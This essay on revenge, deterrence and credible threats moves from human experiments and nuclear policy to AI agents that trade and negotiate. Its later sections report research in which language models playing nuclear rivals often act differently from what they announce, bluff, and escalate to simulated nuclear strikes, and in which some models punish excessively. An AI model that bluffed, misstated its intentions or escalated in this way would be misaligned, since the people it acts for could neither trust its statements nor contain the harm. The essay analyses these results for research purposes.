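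One account starts from the usual problem that a purely calculating government would have no reason to launch a second strike. On this account, people expect pleasure from hurting someone who has hurt them, and that expectation overrides the calculation. Because everyone has felt this impulse, everyone recognises it in others. An enemy therefore expects retaliation even where it would achieve nothing, and decides not to attack.

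McDermott and her co-authors explain the impulse to take revenge by natural selection. Human ancestors lived in groups of rarely more than 150 people, where anyone who let an injury pass could expect more injuries. Those who reliably hit back suffered less exploitation and left slightly more descendants. They only had to enjoy revenge and didn't have to understand deterrence, just as babies prefer sugar water to plain water without knowing anything about calories. On this account, revenge evolved partly because it deters, but the avenger isn't thinking about deterrence. This makes the threat more believable, because someone who stops to ask whether revenge is worthwhile may decide that it isn't.

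The wish for revenge would then work as a commitment device, which ties a person in advance to an act they would otherwise have reason to avoid. Khrushchev claimed that his automatic rockets would do the same. McDermott and colleagues think such automatic systems are psychologically redundant, because few people doubt that a country would retaliate after a devastating attack.

The wish for revenge adds less credibility to threats made on behalf of allies, because people feel less vengeful about harm to others. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people who didn't know how someone would treat them took that person's mistreatment of others as a warning, and punished it. People who did know based their punishment on how they themselves were treated instead. This may be another reason why small garrisons, like the American troops in West Berlin, help to deter attacks on allies, since the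 soldiers' deaths would give the defender's own public something to avenge.

### How far the argument holds

Some people doubt that a destroyed country would retaliate. Denis Healey said he would not have. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of Americans, Japanese and South Koreans that found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation. But deterrence does not require certain retaliation, and in the earlier example a chance just above 1% was enough. A wish for revenge that led one officer in twenty to retaliate would easily provide that chance. McDermott and colleagues therefore claim more than they need, and the weaker claim, that a wish for revenge makes retaliation likely enough to deter, is quite plausible.

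The evolutionary explanation is harder to test, and it gives nobody a reason to act on the impulse for revenge. An impulse that once helped people survive can later harm them, as the taste for sugar now damages their teeth. In a small band, an avenger usually lived on among people who had learned to fear him, but a destroyed state has no future in which to benefit from being feared.

An enemy also has to believe that the rage is real. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, a plan he called the madman theory. The plan does not seem to have worked. McDermott and colleagues say that even real rage would not deter a terrorist group that can scatter before anyone strikes back, or a leader who doesn't mind dying.

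After an attack, retaliating out of revenge can deter only later opponents. This is the argument from reputation, so retaliation driven by anger has to meet the break-even rule like any other punishment.

### Stated and actual reasons for punishing

Officials who recommend punishment usually say that it will deter others. Psychologists have tested whether people who give this reason choose punishments that fit it. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) used the fact that the sentence needed to deter a crime can differ from the sentence the offender deserves. If the police catch only one offender in ten, the penalty has to be ten times as severe as when they catch everyone to be equally discouraging on average. Someone concerned with deterrence should therefore punish a crime more when it is hard to detect, and also when the sentence will get a lot of publicity, even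 though neither fact changes what the offender deserves.

In their first experiment, 336 Princeton students read about a crime and chose a punishment on a scale from 1 to 7. Some read about an embezzler, and others about someone who illegally dumped toxic waste. In another version, the embezzler either gave the money to underpaid workers or spent it on himself. The researchers separately varied how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get.

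| Average punishment chosen | Little need for deterrence | Great need for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Less blameworthy offender | 4.09 | 4.17 |
| More blameworthy offender | 5.34 | 5.46 |

Blame raised the punishment by about 1.3 points, while the need for deterrence made no statistically significant difference. A second experiment, with 329 students, confirmed that participants had noticed the facts about detection and publicity, even though they didn't use them.

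A third experiment, with 351 students, compared these choices with what people said they wanted. Before sentencing, participants rated how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. They rated prevention 5.5 out of 7 and catching the offender 4.2, so they seemed to care more about the future. But they did not rate prevention higher when the crime was hard to detect. They rated it slightly higher when the embezzler's motive was selfish, and their sentences again depended only on blame.

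These students had nothing to lose by punishing, and they may have thought it unfair to punish one offender more because others were hard to catch. The results show only that deterrence didn't determine how much they punished; they may still have cared about it. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples, where people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences. Older research on the death penalty found that supporters who cited deterrence still supported it when they saw strong evidence that it didn't deter.

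Wanting an offender to get a fitting sentence is also not quite the same as wanting revenge. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, came closer to measuring the wish for revenge by letting people pay for a punishment that the offender would never discover. At a laboratory in Zurich, 111 men played 54 short games with different partners for real money. In each game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by 2 francs for each franc spent.

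In half of the games, the trustee would get a letter about any punishment, while in the other half the punishment was hidden. Trustees did not know how much the experimenters had multiplied the money by, so they could not work out from their final earnings whether anyone had punished them. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

Participants paid to punish trustees who returned nothing, even when the punishment was hidden. They punished more when the trustee had cheated them than when he had cheated the bystander. Disliking unequal earnings could explain some of this, and *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* treats that as the main motive. To test this, Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer decided what the trustee returned. Participants spent significantly less on punishment in those games, although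 the earnings were just as unequal.

They also punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out. This looks like a wish to deter, although some punishers may have wanted the trustee to feel bad. Afterwards, they rated how much different motives had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. Deterrence averaged 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher spent more on open punishment than on hidden punishment (a correlation of about 0.42), but ratings for retribution were unrelated to spending on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.02).

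People who give deterrence as their reason are therefore often stating only one of their two real motives. They leave out the wish for revenge, either because they are ashamed of it or because they don't know they have it. Groups may be a little better at putting deterrence ahead of revenge. *Third-Party Punishment* (2014) reports that groups punished more when a penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive, which offers some hope that cabinets would do the same.

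### Public support for retaliation

Students punishing embezzlers are in a very different position from a government considering war. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested what Americans would accept in a war that began with an attack on them. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, participants read invented news stories in which Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing as many people as Japan had at Pearl Harbor, and the United States then invaded Iran. Participants could choose to continue the ground war, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or to bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

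More than half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to the ground war. According to War on the Rocks, only a strike that would kill 2 million was less popular than the ground war, and in every version at least 59% would have supported the president's decision to bomb. People who favoured the death penalty for murder were more likely to support the strike, which suggests that a wish to punish played a part. It was probably not the only motive, because the strike would also have saved American soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that in new surveys with the same scenario, a substantial share again supported using nuclear weapons against civilians, even though the United States would have won the war without them.

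Peter Liberman's *An Eye for an Eye* (2006) found the same link with the death penalty in opinion about real wars. Americans who supported the death penalty were also more likely to support war against states they saw as wrongdoers. Rachel Stein's *War and Revenge* (2015) compared countries and found that between 1945 and 2001, democracies that kept the death penalty were more likely to start using force against other states than democracies that had abolished it. Stein argues that leaders can win support for war more easily where more citizens believe in revenge. But the death penalty is a rough measure of that belief, and countries that keep it may differ in other ways that make them more warlike.

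Public opinion can affect whether officials favor carrying out a deterrent threat. Smetana and colleagues tested this with British members of parliament and with British and American government employees who worked on policy. In one scenario, the president or prime minister had promised a devastating nuclear response to any use of chemical weapons, and Iran had used them anyway, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 civilians. Officials who read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response were more willing to recommend one than officials who read that public support was low.

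Public opinion mattered less when North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. It influenced British government employees, but had no statistically significant effect on the Americans or the members of parliament. In a third scenario, where India threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, all three groups found the threat more credible when they read that the Indian public supported it. This is some of the best experimental evidence that an angry public can make a threat believable, though people may support a nuclear strike for reasons other than revenge.

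That support can also change. Smetana and colleagues describe studies in which Americans became less willing to use nuclear weapons after they were reminded of the rules against attacking civilians or given a vivid description of a nuclear explosion's effects. If a few sentences can do this in a survey, an enemy would be unwise to assume that the public's wish for revenge is fixed, and so would a government that relies on it.

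### How revenge misleads

People can direct their anger at the wrong target when the guilty party is unknown or out of reach. In 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour. Nobody found direct evidence that Spain was responsible, but Americans already saw Spain as an enemy, and the explosion helped push them into war. President McKinley later blamed inflamed public opinion for ruining the chance of a peaceful solution. In 2017 Liberman and Linda Skitka reported that Americans who wanted revenge for the September 2001 attacks were more likely to support invading Iraq, even though Iraq had not carried out the attacks.

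McDermott and colleagues trace such mistakes to the habit of treating a group as one person and blaming every member for what one did. People do this most readily when the group looks united to outsiders. For a defender who cares about reputation, hitting the wrong country wastes most of the punishment, because the real attacker learns that it can escape punishment.

Revenge also tends to be excessive. McDermott and colleagues distinguish it from negative reciprocity, a measured response meant to change the other side's behavior. They associate negative reciprocity with anger, and revenge with hatred. They cite an experiment on the Arab–Israeli conflict in which making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them hate the other side reduced it. A government that hates its opponent may therefore stop looking for a punishment that would lead to a settlement.

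Talk of deterrence can hide excessive punishment. Carlsmith and colleagues asked 96 of their participants to choose a punishment twice more, once based on what the offender deserved and once to deter crime. The average punishment was 3.8 at first, 3.7 when based on desert and 4.8 when meant to deter. Participants chose harsher punishments for deterrence whether or not the crime was hard to detect. To them, deterring seemed to mean little more than punishing harder. A minister who asks advisers for a response that will deter may likewise get little more than a harsher response.

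A feud can follow, because the other side wants revenge too. If each side inflicts a fifth more harm than it last suffered, the harm is about six times as great after ten rounds. In the earlier example, punishment lowered the chance of a later attack from 0.5 to 0.3. If it instead gives a particular opponent a new grievance and raises the chance to 0.6, the defender loses 10 and is also less safe. Restraint can stop the cycle. After British troops burned the American ship *Caroline* in 1837, several rounds of retaliation followed, but the two governments settled the matter by treaty in 1842.

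People who take revenge often don't get the satisfaction they expect. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* describes a brain-scan study in which people considering how to punish a cheating partner showed more activity in an area that processes rewards. But McDermott and colleagues report that in several experiments most people felt worse after retaliating.

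An official who wants revenge has good reason to present that wish as concern for reputation. Colleagues may object to killing people out of anger, but they can hardly check a claim about what unnamed future enemies will conclude. The official may also sincerely believe the claim, as many of Crockett's punishers seem to have done.

### Checking a proposed punishment for revenge

A decision-maker can suppose that nobody, including the offender, will ever learn of the punishment. If punishment still seems necessary, deterrence can't be the whole reason. Unless the purpose is defence, the remaining reason is a belief that the offender deserves to suffer, or a wish to see it happen.

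The next step is to look for a less harmful public response from which later opponents would learn nearly as much. Suppose a government is deciding how to punish its neighbour's missile test, and its officials make these estimates.

| Response | Government's loss | Later losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the responsible officials' foreign assets | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Impose a general embargo | 10 | 12 | 2 |

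Both responses pass the break-even rule. But a minister who insists on the embargo is accepting the loss of another 8 to prevent another 3, and should have to give a reason other than deterrence for the difference of 5.

A response that requires even less sacrifice may sometimes satisfy people. Crockett and colleagues note earlier experiments in which expressing disapproval substituted for inflicting a loss. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, thinks the aim of revenge is deterrence, so he hopes institutions can meet the need behind it in other ways. A public condemnation may calm the defender's own citizens, but later opponents learn little from it about the defender's resolve because it requires almost no sacrifice.

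People in the experiments reported their own motives poorly, so asking officials about theirs is not enough. A leader can instead use Carlsmith's method and change the facts. One adviser could estimate the right response assuming that fifteen later opponents are watching, and another assuming that there are only two. In the earlier worked example, punishment meant a loss of 10 but prevented losses of 11.4 when there were fifteen opponents. With two, it would prevent losses of only 2.7. If both advisers recommend the same strike with the same confidence, the number of opponents has not affected their advice. Doing this before any attack, while nobody is angry, would be better still.

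If a hostile army has seized an ally's territory and careful estimates favour a strike, a minister's wish for revenge is not a reason to reject it. A submarine officer who feels that firing is necessary has no such estimates to support that feeling.

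## Deciding for AI agents that meet repeatedly or in large numbers

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts with little supervision to carry out a task. Suppose a manufacturer uses one to buy components, and the sellers also use agents. The manufacturer's agent warns a seller that it will stop ordering if the seller leaks the manufacturer's confidential bids to competitors, and the seller leaks them anyway. Ending the orders would mean paying more elsewhere and would not undo the leak, so the agent faces the same choice as a government whose deterrent threat has failed.

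The evidence on states concerns governments that last for decades under well-known names. Their wars and retreats are public, and other governments keep records of them. Outsiders still have to guess how much a government cares about a particular island, which gives them a reason to study its past behavior. An AI agent may lack any of these features.

An operator can start an agent in seconds and delete it when the task is done. If sellers can't tell whether next month's buyer is the one that cut off a competitor, they can't connect the punishment with anyone. A seller with a bad record can also return under a new name. Much of what agents do happens in private messages that only their owners can read. But a marketplace could publish every broken contract, which would give its agents fuller records than any state has.

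For punishment to build a reputation, opponents also have to remember it. Many language-model agents carry nothing from one conversation to the next except notes their developers let them keep. If a seller's agent keeps no notes, punishing one leak doesn't change its chance of leaking again, so the buyer gains no reputational benefit. A buyer's interests may be easier to find out than a state's. A seller who knows the buyer's budget and alternatives can estimate how much losing a supplier would matter to the buyer, and according to Press's current calculus theory, opponents judge threats this way.

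### Two hundred sellers

Suppose all four conditions hold. The buyer would lose 10 by ending the orders and 8 from each later leak. Another 200 sellers will each have one opportunity to leak. Hearing about one punishment lowers a seller's probability of leaking from 0.12 to 0.10. Without discounting, the buyer gains 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 for each seller who hears the news.

| Share of sellers who see the record | Number of sellers | Benefit of punishing | Carry out a threat that costs 10? |
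|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.6 | No |
| 25% | 50 | 8 | No |
| 50% | 100 | 16 | Yes |
| 100% | 200 | 32 | Yes |

Punishing becomes worthwhile when 63 sellers see it, but the effect on each seller is so small that a buyer could easily misjudge it. If the true difference were 0.005, the benefit would be only 8 even if every seller were watching. Telling a leak rate of 10% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 4,000 dealings of each kind. A busy marketplace could collect that much evidence in a week, but governments will never have that much about wars.

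When more sellers can see how each buyer responds to a leak, every buyer has a stronger reason to punish, and this can leave the group worse off. Suppose 200 buyers each suffer one leak. If only 5% of sellers see each buyer's response, no buyer punishes. If all sellers see it, every buyer punishes and has a net gain of 22. But each punishment also harms the seller who loses a customer, say by 30. The 200 punishments then do 8,000 of damage, 2,000 to buyers and 6,000 to sellers, and prevent 800 leaks worth 6,400. The group loses 1,600 because each buyer, though right about its own gain, leaves out the seller's loss of 30.

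The group could also save less than 6,400, because a seller who no longer dares to leak one buyer's bids may leak another's instead. And if a buyer has to punish every later leak to keep its reputation, it will punish about 20 times and lose 200 to prevent leaks worth 32.

The group suffers when many agents are watching but each is only slightly deterred. The damage would be small if punishment deterred almost everyone, as it does in the early rounds of Kreps and Wilson's model. Whoever runs the marketplace could reduce the damage by capping penalties or by letting buyers avoid sellers with a record of leaking.

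### Copies, updates and new owners

Experiments about states found that countries and their leaders each acquire reputations. Similarly, an AI agent's record could attach to the running copy, the underlying model, the instructions it was following or the company that owns it. Observers should attach the record to whatever will determine the next decision. If training made the agent punish, other agents built on the same model will probably punish too. If the owner ordered the punishment, observers can infer little from it about how the same model would act for someone else.

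Suppose the manufacturer runs 100 copies of its agent, and each will deal with two of the 200 later sellers. A copy that counts only its own sellers expects a benefit of 0.32 from punishing, so it doesn't punish. If sellers treat the copies as one buyer, the benefit to the company is 32, so it should tell each copy to count all the company's later dealings. When copies share a reputation, one that lets a leak go unpunished also damages the reputation of the others. Sellers also learn little from a second punishment by another copy, because they have already seen how that model responds to those instructions.

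Copies of a model may behave differently if their instructions differ even slightly. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small, openly available models in five kinds of economic and social game. Swapping the order of two actions in the prompt, without changing the wording or payoffs, lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. An agent's record is therefore most reliable as evidence of how the same model will act with the same prompt.

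Updating an agent can shorten the time for which its reputation is useful. If the developer replaces the model after 40 more sellers, and observers then disregard the old model's record, the benefit of punishing falls from 32 to 6.4. Observers may not disregard it, since the Americans in Renshon and colleagues' experiment still relied on a country's record after its leader changed. With an agent, the old record is a good guide only if the update kept much of the old behaviour, which outsiders can rarely see.

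A new owner can keep an agent's name and history while changing its instructions. Someone could buy an agent known for keeping its word, break a few promises for profit and abandon it. Sellers who didn't know about the sale would trust the agent's record more than they should. A marketplace that publishes records should therefore also publish each agent's model version and owner, with the date of each change.

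### Agents that can read one another

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have looked for sources of credibility other than an agent's track record. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It draws on game theory and international relations, and treats as a central problem credibility, meaning whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says.

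In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä classifies how AI systems might bind themselves. Expecting to meet again is one familiar source of trust. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling seems less risky than lending it to a stranger, partly because siblings will deal with each other many more times. But Leskelä points out that this kind of credibility depends on lucky circumstances, and would prefer methods that suit a wide range of agreements and don't rely on one kind of AI design.

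One such method is to let others read an agent's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games between programs that can read each other. A program can cooperate with an exact copy of itself and refuse to cooperate with anything else, so two copies will cooperate even if they meet only once and have no history. In the same way, a buyer could publish a program that stops ordering from any seller who leaks. Sellers who have read it already know what it will do, so watching it punish someone doesn't change what they expect.

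Today's language models are much harder to read, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret reliably. An inspector would have to rely on tests or on what the developer discloses about training. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 50% chance that the buyer's agent always punishes, and that otherwise it punishes a third of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing one punishment raises the estimate by 25 percentage points, to 75%. If an inspection has already raised the estimate to 90%, the same punishment adds only about 6 points, bringing it to about 96%.

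Inspecting an agent can also fail to reveal what its owner will do. The owner may show one program and run another, or step in to cancel a punishment. A record of what happened covers the owner's conduct too, so it stays useful when sellers can inspect the agent but not its owner.

When inspection works well, the owner has to decide whether to punish before making the threat. Other sellers learn nothing new about the program when the orders end after a leak, because they have already read it. But if the owner had kept the power to call off the punishment, those sellers would have feared the threat less from the start. Governments face the same trade-off with automatic retaliation.

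The power to make binding commitments can also help an aggressor. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, warns that an agent able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats, which would help extortionists and encourage brinkmanship. Ransomware, for instance, works better if victims are sure that paying will get their data back. Threats from AI-controlled weapons could become more common if their users could attach complicated demands and be believed. Others can adapt to and exploit an agent that commits to cooperating whatever happens. The report also notes that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally benefits the agent that has it. As with the 200 buyers, however, others may not benefit.

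### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed its opponent's credibility, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither had to do what it had announced.

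The models relied heavily on their opponents' records. Claude called GPT-5.2's side "systematic bluffers" after it repeatedly did less than it announced. In games without a deadline, opponents did well by treating GPT-5.2 as harmless, and GPT-5.2 lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. Its opponents still expected restraint when GPT-5.2 was losing and had no time left to recover. Near the end of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out nuclear war.

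Past actions theory describes well how the models made predictions here, but present interests would have been a better guide in the deadline games. Claude came close to this point when it wrote that "desperation may override those constraints", but it still predicted a milder move than the one GPT-5.2 made. The theory of reputation similarly implies that past actions may be a poor guide to last rounds.

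However, the prompts encouraged the models to use the record. They listed the opponent's last five announcements next to its actions, marked the mismatches, and kept major deceptions on the list for longer. They also required the models to judge credibility before every move. A model that has just read such a list will probably refer to it. Payne's games therefore can't show whether models would look up an opponent's past if the prompts didn't supply it.

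Payne also counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. To judge whether the threats worked, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The threats helped if that rate was below 27% and backfired if it was higher.

A better record of following through made little difference to how often opponents de-escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often didn't carry them out, while Claude made 34 and its actions matched its words more closely. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. The models described Claude's threats as more credible, but only changes in what opponents do matter for the break-even rule.

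The models often acted differently from what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but usually went further than it had announced once the crisis approached nuclear use. These figures cover intentions for the coming turn and don't measure how often a model carried out a deterrent threat after its opponent had crossed the line.

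Carrying out nuclear strikes seldom made the other side retreat. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in 18% of cases according to Payne's main text and 14% according to the appendix. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

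The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a large enough lead won the game. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. A player who follows those rules and warnings will avoid concessions even without a general view about reputation.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of deadline and scenario are hard to separate. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models. The safest lesson is that an agent's record in some circumstances can be a bad guide to its behavior in others. An owner who tests an agent's restraint in negotiations should do so both with and without a deadline.

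### Punishment in repeated games

Simpler games make it easier to see who is punishing whom. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Elif Akata and co-authors had models play many short games repeatedly, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent had defected once. This strongly deters an opponent who knows about it and never slips, but if the opponent defects once by mistake, both players lose all the later gains from cooperation.

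In a later study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, Payne found that different companies' models played such games differently. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, whereas OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly against hostile opponents. A threat that would be believable from one company's model might not be believable from another's.

Economists often study costly punishment in a public goods game. In Bin Tareaf's version, four agents each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot returns 0.4 points to every agent, so the group gains from contributions, but each agent earns more by keeping its points. In some runs, agents could then give up 1 point to take 3 away from another agent. People usually contribute more when they can punish each other.

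With language models, the option to punish often lowered contributions instead of raising them. Bin Tareaf found that it lowered final-round contributions for four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishing. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

A punishment can influence only an agent that learns from it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. People's contributions decline over the rounds as they see others keeping their points. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. Someone who punished such an opponent would lose c and get nothing back.

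More capable models may respond better. Bin Tareaf also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so rejecting a low offer means giving up points to punish the proposer. In one variant, a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, so it made sense to reject anything lower and accept anything higher. Only one of the twelve models did this reliably, and it was the only one trained to reason before answering. Another model always accepted 10 points when rejecting the offer would have given it 40.

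*Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on public goods games, reports in its title that reasoning models become free-riders. An agent that calculates its incentives well should be easier to deter with a believable threat, but it should also be more tempted to let an offence pass when punishing is not in its interest.

Agents can also punish by refusing to help. In the donation game, one player can give something up to provide a larger benefit to another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested language-model agents that play this game repeatedly and publish comments on one another's conduct. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such comments can sustain cooperation when agents read them before acting. A donor that refuses to help a selfish player keeps what it would have given up, so c is below zero and the donor needs no reputational benefit to justify the refusal.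 The buyer's agent would be in this position if it could find another seller at the same price.

Gossip works less well when agents have heard different things. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues in which otherwise stable rules for judging reputations can break down when observers have different information. Suppose one agent refuses to help a player it believes is selfish. A second agent, which thinks well of that player, sees an unprovoked refusal and lowers its opinion of the first. Other agents may then punish the second for how it treats the first, and so on through the group.

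All these results could change with the next model or a differently worded prompt. Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated societies of this kind can support only exploratory claims. Models' training data also includes accounts of the classic experiments, so a model that punishes in a famous game may be repeating the published result. One of Bin Tareaf's models began rejecting offers when the payoffs changed, but its threshold was roughly a third of the total, as it usually is for people, instead of 40 points. No player in these games changed owners, received updates that altered its behaviour or faced opponents who could inspect it, so the experiments do not answer the questions about identity and inspection.

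### Whether to give an agent a retributive motive

A designer could make an agent value punishment for its own sake. If punishing a seller by ending the orders were worth 15 to the buyer's agent, the agent would accept a loss of 10 to do it, even if nobody was watching and it would never meet another seller. The wish for revenge works as a commitment device among people in the same way. A designer could set the strength of this wish and let sellers check for it. The motive would add most to deterrence where reputation is weakest, in private dealings and one-off encounters.

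Some models already punish when reputation gives them no reason to. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving four models different personal descriptions. Each participant saw an anonymous player divide 30 points with someone else, and none of them would meet again. The participant had 10 points and could reduce that player's earnings to nothing by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round.

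The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models did not punish an equal split, but their punishment rose sharply as soon as one player kept 16 points and gave 14, and rose little as the division became more unequal than that. The price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. The two reasoning models responded to the price more like people did.

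Liu and colleagues also found that asking participants to rate their emotions made both people and most of the models punish more. A model's report of anger is not good evidence that it feels anything, but the result suggests that a few words in a prompt can make an agent more likely to punish. All four models are now old, but a designer should still test how much an agent already punishes before adding a motive to punish.

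An agent that barely considers what it loses by punishing makes believable threats, but it will also punish trivial offences and wrongly blamed parties at great loss to itself. Suppose sellers leak in 1% of 10,000 dealings, and the buyer's monitoring catches every leak but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest dealings. The agent will punish 100 leaks and 99 honest dealings. An independent check with the same error rate would reduce the 99 to about one, but a second copy of the same model may well repeat the first copy's mistakes.

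The wrongly punished seller may also have a retributive agent, which would see the cancelled orders as an unprovoked attack. Similarly, accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. A competitor could also start a feud deliberately by leaking the bids and planting evidence against the seller. This is easier when the buyer's wish to punish is more predictable.

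Caring about what people deserve can also protect the innocent. An agent that punishes only for its reputation gains as much from punishing an innocent seller as a guilty one, as long as everyone else believes the seller is guilty. An agent that cares about what the seller deserves has a reason to find out whether the seller is guilty. But this is only a reason to make guilt a condition of punishment, which a designer can do without making the agent want anyone to suffer.

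It may also be unclear who is guilty. The copy that leaked the bids may no longer exist, and its owner may have been hacked or may have sold the business. Ending the orders would then hurt a new owner and its workers for something a deleted program did. An agent with a strong wish to punish would find this hard to notice, much like the people who blamed Spain for the sinking of the *Maine*.

A published rule can give the buyer most of the credibility that a retributive motive would. Its agent could stop ordering for six months after two independent checks had confirmed a leak, and sellers could inspect the rule and see that it applied to everyone. The motive would add credibility only in situations the rule didn't cover. Nobody has tested the agent's judgement about whom to blame in those situations, so a designer should leave the motive out and have the agent refer them to a person.
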